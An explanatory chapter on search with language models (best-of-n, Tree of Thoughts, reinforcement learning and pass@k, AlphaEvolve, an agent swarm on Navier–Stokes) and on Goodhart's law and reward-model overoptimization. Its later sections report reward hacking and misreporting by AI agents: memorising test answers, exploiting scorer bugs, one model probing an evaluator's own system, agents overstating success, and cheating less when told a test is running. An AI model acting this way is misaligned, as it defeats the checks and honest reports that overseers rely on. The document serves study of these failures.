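A language model gives every possible next token a probability, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. If we ask it the same question twice, it usually writes two different answers. It can therefore generate candidates for a search, though something else has to test them. It can do this on almost any subject people write about, whereas the Logic Theorist could only produce formulas.

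### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a program asks the model for n answers, scores each with a verifier and keeps the best. The verifier may be a set of software tests, a proof checker or a second trained model. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li et al., 2022) describes a DeepMind system that generated up to a million programs for each problem in a programming contest. About 99% of them failed the problem's example tests. AlphaCode grouped the rest by behaviour, submitted ten and placed near the middle of the human competitors.

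If the verifier is perfect, the method succeeds whenever at least one answer is right. When each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one answer is right | Best of 16 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |

Without a verifier, a program can sample many answers from the model and return the most common one. This works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, taking more samples makes the program more likely to return a wrong answer.

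Best-of-n sampling also wastes work, because every answer starts from the beginning. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. A complete answer is right 2.8% of the time, so the program needs an average of about 35 answers, or 350 steps, to get a correct one. If it could test each step and retry only the ones that failed, it would need about 14 steps.

### Tree of Thoughts

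Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *Tree of Thoughts*. One of their tasks was a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player can subtract 9 from 13 to get 4, subtract one 4 from 10 to get 6, and multiply 6 by the other 4.

The program prompted GPT-4 to suggest possible next steps, then to judge whether the numbers left after each step could still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It kept the best five candidates, extended each by another step and repeated the process. This is beam search with a width of five, using GPT-4 as both the generator and the heuristic.

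The program solved 74% of 100 hard puzzles. GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning once, and 49% when the researchers counted the best of 100 such attempts. The comparison with 49% is fairer, because the 100 attempts produced slightly more text than the tree search did. With a beam of one, the program solved 45%.

The programmers still had to decide what counted as a step and write separate instructions for each kind of problem. Since then, developers have mostly trained models to search within a single piece of generated text.

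### Reasoning as search

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described in detail how it trained a language model by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding it when its final answer was right. One version, R1-Zero, learned without worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work, find mistakes and try other approaches.

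For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The training method compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the group's average r̄ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

The model becomes more likely to write answers with a positive A and less likely to write those with a negative A. If two answers out of eight are right, A is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one.

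The resulting text works somewhat like a depth-first search. The model follows one approach, writes that the approach has failed, and goes back to an earlier point. It can still read the failed attempt, so the text also records what the model has tried, as it did for Ma and Sojoudi's transformer. But no program makes the model list its options or try them all, and the model's own checks can be wrong.

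DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, following AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and gave it up for two reasons. The first was the size of the search space. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, whereas a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, so there are over 10¹⁵ possibilities for the next three tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but this could leave the model stuck in local optima. The second was that DeepSeek found it hard to train a value function, the network that judges unfinished answers. It still thought that tree search could improve a model's answers if a good value function were already available.

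### Does this training find new solutions?

AlphaZero found strategies that its programmers did not know. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning leads language models to new solutions or only makes them more likely to write ones they could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Unlike best-of-n sampling, pass@k doesn't depend on picking out the right answer, so it measures what the model can generate.

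An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 21% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. On a competition test, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

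Six training algorithms gave similar results, but learning from a stronger model's written solutions raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

The formula for the advantage A suggests why problem B suffers. If the model solves B 2% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be wrong 85% of the time. Every reward is then zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Meanwhile, training keeps adjusting the model's weights to do better on problem A, which can make its rare solutions to B even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses are concentrated on problems like B, which the original model solves only occasionally.

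Some critics object to the measure because a model can guess a right answer after bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that, by this measure, training helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading answers to the hardest problems. On one test, the original model gave at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although they could check only a few problems by hand.

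*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that the measure ignores reliability, and also measures how many problems a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. At a 50% threshold, the invented model solves neither problem before training and one afterwards. Someone who needs a dependable answer would prefer the trained model, while someone with a good verifier and ample computing power might prefer the original.

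Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the most informative reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a model with 7 billion weights for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the loss therefore came from training that continued after pass@1 had nearly stopped improving.

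During training, the model also began to solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of the gains may not be new abilities, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so these groups still changed the model. The model became less likely to repeat its failed answers, which left more probability for others. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests. With a refined version of the method, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 competition, a gain of only three problems out of 30. It was almost unchanged on two larger tests, so there is better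 evidence that the method keeps old solutions than that it finds new ones.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got larger gains by giving the model a few of a teacher's solutions before reinforcement learning. Each of three rounds used solutions to 20 problems: ten that the model solved only after slightly more than 32 attempts, and ten just beyond what it could solve in 256. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding about learning from a stronger model, because the teacher supplied some of the new ideas.

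The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began from a partly trained language model. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more consistent. *KARL* (2026) describes agents whose best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in 16. This suggests that the agents gained new abilities, but 16 attempts may be too few to tell, since the original models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed many more to catch up.

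Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where training changes an answer. They had the original model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. They differed at about 4% of tokens.

| Method | Problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
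| Original model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Original model with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The original model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something steered it at a few points. But a few changed tokens can have a large effect, because each one influences everything the model writes afterwards. Here they nearly doubled the length of the answers.

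Two papers from November 2026 show that the effect of training on pass@k still varies. In *What Broke & Why*, training raised one model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that a smaller model's pass@256 on easier problems rose from 94.5% to 96.9% after training. They still concluded that the model already had the knowledge, partly because they found no improvement in how its activations represented reasoning mistakes.

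The usual training method seems to work mostly by making known solutions more likely, at least for mathematics and in the fairly small models that most of these researchers used. This seems to result from how the method chooses and weights problems, rather than from a limit on reinforcement learning in general. The distinction between new and known solutions is also a matter of degree, because a solution that a model would write once in a billion attempts is already in the search space, but nobody would find it by sampling.

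### AlphaEvolve: searching among programs

AlphaEvolve applies the evolutionary loop to computer programs. A language model reads some of the better programs and writes altered versions, which a user-supplied evaluator runs and scores. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most, beat it on several, and fell short on others.

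One example problem is to join 50 points with as many links as possible without making a triangle or a loop of four links. An ordinary local search would add or remove one link at a time. AlphaEvolve instead alters a program that draws all the links. The best arrangement is highly regular, so a short program can describe it, but many of the irregular arrangements where a local search gets stuck may have no short description.

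Strings of 100 bits show why this might help. There are about 10³⁰ of them, but only about 10¹² programs shorter than 40 bits, so at most one string in 10¹⁸ has a program that short. A search among those programs never encounters most of the local optima. It can also change many bits in one step. Changing "put a one in every third place" to "put a one in every fourth place" alters 42 bits, so it can cross a valley that would stop a search flipping one bit at a time. Restricting the search to short programs is a bias like those Mitchell described, and it fails if the best candidate is irregular. Georgiev and colleagues offer the preference for simple programs as a possible explanation of AlphaEvolve's success.

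Generating a new program with a language model takes far more computation than adding a link, so ordinary local search can try many more candidates. To compensate, AlphaEvolve's search mode evolves programs that themselves search for constructions. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and is scored on the best construction it finds. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little computation.

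Early in a run, this tends to favour programs that search widely. Later it favours ones that make small adjustments, much as annealing settles the large features first. The result may depend on a series of programs, each starting from what earlier ones had found.

More capable language models usually needed fewer attempts. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it still beat the previous record for a few dollars. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that weaker models add variety, which crossover in a genetic algorithm also needs.

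The score has to reflect partial progress. In a problem about making cylinders touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs, which gives no credit for bringing two cylinders closer together. AlphaEvolve also sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of finding a real solution.

The most striking case concerned Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a q by q grid where lines wrap round at the edges according to the rules of a finite number system. A set is a Nikodym set if every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

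When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to build sets that leave out roughly q^(3/2) points. Georgiev and colleagues first gave AlphaEvolve the problem without any hint, and its sets left out only about q log q points. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000, while q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million. The researchers then ran it again, telling it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known result.

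The hint changed only which programs the language model was likely to propose, while the search space and the score stayed the same. The model may have stopped refining an approach that could not reach the target, or the figure may have led it to draw on related work. This was a single comparison, so chance may also have contributed. But if the hint did make the difference, the first run failed because of what its generator tended to propose, since a better program was already in the search space.

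### Repair rules and research teams

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve to look for rules that repair a faulty object through small changes. One problem starts with n sets of n vectors, each set a basis, meaning none of its vectors is a linear combination of the others. Rota's basis conjecture implies that we can always rearrange the vectors into n new bases, each containing one vector from every original set. With the new sets written as columns, a repair rule swaps vectors between columns until every column is a basis.

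Complete success was so rare that rewarding nothing else would have left the search on a plateau, so Bérczi gave credit for each valid column. He also tested rules on several disguised versions of the same problem and often used the worst score, so that a rule could not succeed by relying on arbitrary labels. The experiments produced explicit rules and new conjectures, but no proofs.

Some research has no obvious score to optimise. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, studied Station, a system in which six agents choose their own questions, run experiments and read one another's reports. In one task, the agents had to investigate whether a network that plays Sokoban plans, without seeing the paper by Bush and colleagues on the same question. They recovered an average of 75.8% of the paper's main findings over three runs, but missed that the network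 plans from both ends of a route.

Without a score, agents may abandon a hard question for an easier one. Station therefore has a supervisor agent that makes each of the others commit to a line of research for a minimum period, and it periodically asks them to reconsider whether their work matters. When Du and Chung removed both features, the agents recovered only 57.9% of the findings. This result comes from one task, but it suggests that without these features the agents dropped useful lines of research too soon.

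Bush and colleagues' paper may have been in the language models' training data, but memorisation alone probably doesn't explain the result, because other systems built on similar models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a system of AI agents proved that a flow can reach infinite speed if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

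The search began on 1 September 2026 and covered all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and let agents communicate only within their group. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they sometimes do not. This kept both possibilities open, whereas a single group might have settled on one early.

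People then made some of the largest decisions about which lines of work to drop. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that the related Navier–Stokes problem was the most promising, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.

OpenAI also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new instructions. The group that succeeded had received such instructions. Combining ideas in this way resembles crossover, except that Codex selected which ideas to pass on.

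OpenAI has not explained how the agents within a group divided the work or decided that an approach had failed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many promising approaches the agents dropped, or whether the problem needed nearly as many as 10,000 agents.

The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. On Navier–Stokes alone, they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

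Even a search of this size depended heavily on its starting point. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to build a flow with infinite speed by combining an endless series of smooth layers. Their version did not meet the conditions of the prize problem because the outside force was not smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system relied heavily on their work, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI adopted the method he was using with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge after hearing of their progress, and that OpenAI denies this.

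GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into the language of the proof checker Lean and verify it. Lean checks every step, so the result does not depend on the agents' judgement of their work. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked matches the prize problem.

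## What stronger search does to an imperfect objective

Most searches have no proof checker and rely on a score that is only usually right. The more candidates such a search examines, the more likely it is to find one whose score is far too high. Researchers call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong as a general rule. Searching harder can eventually undo its earlier gains, but with some kinds of error it keeps improving the result.

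### Two kinds of error

Suppose every candidate has a true value, and its score is that value plus an error. Best-of-n sampling picks the candidate with the highest score. A high score can come from a high value, a large positive error or both, so the chosen candidate is usually worth less than its score. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

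First, let the values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate that scores t is then worth t/2 on average, because value and error vary in the same way and so contribute equally to any total. More generally, the value's share of the score is

Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

If the errors had three times the variance of the values, a candidate scoring t would be worth t/4 on average. Even then, candidates with higher scores would still be better on average.

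Now suppose the program scores 999 in every 1,000 candidates correctly, but a bug adds at least 100 points to the other one. One in ten of these errors exceeds 1,000 points, one in 100 exceeds 10,000, and so on. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, because extreme cases are far more common than under a normal distribution. A candidate with an error beats every candidate without one. If several have errors, the one with the largest error almost always wins, so the winner is worth about as much as a candidate picked at random.

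| Candidates, n | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, rare bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The score with rare bugs gives better results with up to 100 candidates, but with 10,000 it is no better than choosing at random. Testing might not reveal the problem, since someone who checked 100 random candidates by hand would have a 90% chance of finding no errors.

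*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that such a collapse can't happen if the score is wrong by at most ε for every possible candidate, because choosing the highest-scoring candidate then loses at most 2ε in true value. The best candidate scores at most ε below its true value, the highest-scoring candidate scores at least as much as the best one, and its true value is at most ε below its own score. If ε is 0.1, the chosen candidate's true value is within 0.2 of the best candidate's. The guarantee doesn't hold if the errors are only known to be small on the candidates someone happened to test.

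Pass-or-fail tests have a similar weakness. Suppose a language model solves a programming problem in 10% of its attempts, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, the accepted program is correct 69% of the time. For a problem that it solves in only 1% of attempts, the figure is 17%. Allowing more attempts raises the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier research that found this kind of limit in real software tests and showed that the best number of attempts is often small.

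### Reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring what happens when training optimises too hard against a reward model requires many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They treated its score as the true value and used it to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, which they then used to train and test smaller "proxy" models. They then used a proxy to select answers or to train a language model, and measured how the gold score changed.

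The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. To compare runs, the researchers measured how far each procedure had moved from the original model, using a quantity called KL divergence. This is the average, over the answers the new procedure gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Best-of-n sampling makes an answer at percentile u of the proxy's ranking n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, where u runs from 0 to 1. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

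KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.4 for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the changes in the gold score closely followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, where the gold score has risen by 1. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the gold score is back where it started. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

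Normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in true value, because with such errors true value would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think most of the fall comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Larger proxies and more data improved the results. Using a language model with 6 billion weights instead of 1.2 billion to write the answers barely changed where the gold score peaked. This is some evidence that a more capable generator does not always pass the peak sooner. However, the researchers noted that these models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

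*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how much it helps to train a proxy on more data. The gold model had 70 billion weights, and the proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached by choosing among up to 8,192 answers grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow: increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

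In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so n can grow roughly in proportion to that number. Both experiments used a model in place of people, so neither measured the further harm that occurs when people's ratings differ from what they want.

### Loopholes in mathematics and programming

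Some of the evaluators that scored AlphaEvolve's constructions had loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a condition such as positivity, which has to hold everywhere but which a program can check at only finitely many points. For instance, cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number but −1 halfway between them, so it would pass a positivity test that used only whole numbers. Other loopholes came from using cheap, unreliable language models in the evaluation.

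Coding agents are language models that write, run and revise programs, often until a set of tests passes. An agent is reward hacking when it passes the tests or gets a high score without doing the job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this in 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to a whole operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second set, which any genuine solution should also pass. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the hidden tests still revealed reward hacking, and the gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for smaller models. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which, like the robot's stored list of moves, would fail as soon as the task changed.

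Other measurements of reward hacking vary widely. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their programs in 0% to 2.1% of cases when the problem was clear, but in 22% to 44% when it was ambiguous. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and classified 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking.

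Unclear instructions explain at most part of this behaviour. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the *BAITBENCH* rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code, yet rejected cheating when asked about it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a test in which the reward-hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended.

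Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating when it tested models' hacking skills. Each task hides a string of characters in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit how a model may look for it. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to break the rules some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers that were not part of the task. AISI accidentally made one task impossible, and the model kept trying, eventually running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system. That attempt failed, but because the task had no legitimate solution, the search could only have found a way to pass by breaking the rules.

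Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the testing organisation METR found GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or used loopholes more than any public model it had evaluated. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or far more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

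Some newer models cheat much less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios, with five runs of each version. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all came from models by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Low cheating rates in tests may not carry over to ordinary work, though. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment on a single task, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Ofria's digital organisms had also behaved differently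 during a test, but in response to particular inputs rather than a statement about the test's purpose.

Coding agents seem to misbehave less often in everyday use than in tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. This figure excludes milder cases, and many ordinary tasks probably offer no easy shortcut.

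The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. NIST, the American standards agency, describes experiments with deliberately impossible versions of common tests, in which more capable models generally cheated more often. *EvilGenie* found the opposite among Anthropic's reasoning models, and AISI found no clear trend. AISI concluded that training methods matter a great deal, which would explain why models of similar ability can differ so much in how often they cheat.

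### Stopping short of the highest score

One remedy is to stop searching once a candidate is good enough. Herbert Simon called this satisficing in the 1950s, and saw it as the way people with limited time and knowledge make most decisions. In a program, it also limits the amount of searching that could turn up errors in the score, but only if the standard is modest. The table compares several rules for choosing a candidate, using the earlier score with rare bugs.

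| Rule | Chance of choosing a bug | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| First to score at least 2 | 4% | 2.3 |
| First to score at least 3 | 43% | 1.9 |
| First to score at least 4 | 97% | 0.1 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 100% | 0.0 |

Satisficing works well here with a threshold of 2, but with a threshold of 4, almost every acceptable candidate has a bug, because bug-free candidates that good are much rarer than candidates with bugs.

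The last two rules are quantilizers, as Jessica Taylor called them in 2016. A quantilizer takes a trusted source of candidates, such as actions people have taken, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Any kind of candidate is then at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If one action in a million is disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, however badly the score ranks the actions. But the guarantee depends on how rarely the source produces disasters, and it becomes weaker as q gets smaller.

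Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it can make a candidate at most n times as likely. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) chose n by measuring both scores on a sample of answers and finding where true quality peaked. They also tried softened selection, in which the program chooses among the n answers with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large one makes it ordinary best-of-n. In one test, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 answers per prompt, softened selection with the right λ raised average true quality by about 10% compared with best-of-n.

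Khalaf and colleagues state that true quality can change direction at most once as n, the number of answers sampled, grows, which would make the peak easy to find. That seems to need an extra condition, such as quality rising with the score up to some point and falling after it. Suppose instead that the only good answers are those in the bottom half by score and those in the top 1% but outside the top 0.01%. The chance that the highest-scoring answer is good is then 51% for one answer, 10% for the best of 10, 90% for the best of 1,000 and almost zero for the best of 100,000, so it changes direction twice.

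### Penalties for moving away from a trusted model

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. The program maximises

average score − β × KL,

where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was about the same with the penalty as without it, although they warned that the result could depend on other settings.

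Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², so the original model produces an error above a million once in a trillion answers. A new model behaves like the original except that it gives such answers once in 10,000. Its average score rises by about 100 or more, because 1,000,000/10,000 = 100. The KL divergence is only

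0.0001 × log(0.0001/10⁻¹²) − 0.0001 ≈ 0.0017,

which is less than a hundredth of the distance for the best of two answers. Meanwhile 99.99% of answers are as good as before and no better. With even rarer and larger errors, the average score can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

If the errors are light-tailed, like normal errors, and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value, without limit if true value is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues obtained similar results for a program that accepts any candidate above a threshold, which they suggest as a model of satisficing. As the threshold rises, the average accepted candidate becomes no better than a random one if the errors are heavy-tailed enough, but keeps getting better if they are sufficiently light-tailed.

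They tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, so this extreme failure may be uncommon with current reward models. They also doubt that real errors are independent of true value, so the favourable theorem may not apply either. Limiting the range of the score would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but not reward hacking. For example, a coding test that gives either 0 or 1 has no extreme scores, but an agent can still get a 1 by memorising the answers.

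### Verifiers that are hard to fool

A better verifier reduces the errors themselves. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* do this by covering cases that an agent cannot memorise. Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

Proof checkers such as Lean are the hardest verifiers to fool. Georgiev and colleagues used Lean to check a proof about a construction that AlphaEvolve found in a three-dimensional geometry problem. Another AI system, Deep Think, wrote the proof, which establishes a formula for the construction's size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof to translate, so the researchers checked it by hand. Later systems can translate much harder proofs, as GPT-6 Astra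 did for Navier–Stokes.

A checked proof proves only the statement someone wrote down. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A mathematician who forgets this may write a statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one. The search works on the statement as written, and a stronger search is more likely to find an unexpected proof of it. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the original question. People can check a short statement far more easily than a long proof, but tasks such as giving good advice may have no exact statement.

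### The case for weak search

A weak search often stops before it reaches the harmful candidates. With the rare bugs, picking the best of ten candidates gives about two thirds of the highest gain in the table, with only a 1% chance of choosing a bug. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument about advanced AI in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective in a complex world leads to catastrophe if the system is extremely competent, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

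This gives less protection when loopholes are common or close to the starting point. If one candidate in ten had a bug, even picking the best of ten would select a buggy one 65% of the time. Feldt's aircraft-braking programs found the overflow in the simulator almost immediately, on 1997 computers.

A weak search can also make cheating more likely if it fails to find a real solution. In *SpecBench*, the smaller models had the larger gaps. The likelihood of cheating seems to depend on how hard it is to find a real solution compared with a false one, and greater ability can make either easier to find.

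In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) accept that limited optimisation can be safe, but argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where it becomes harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. The best-of-n experiments suggest that the claim about locating this point is too strong for some tasks. Gao and colleagues predicted the decline well beyond their original data, and Khalaf and colleagues estimated the peak from a sample of true scores. Both methods need a trustworthy measure of true value for at least some candidates. Where people cannot tell a good result from one that only looks good, they have nothing to calibrate the limit against.
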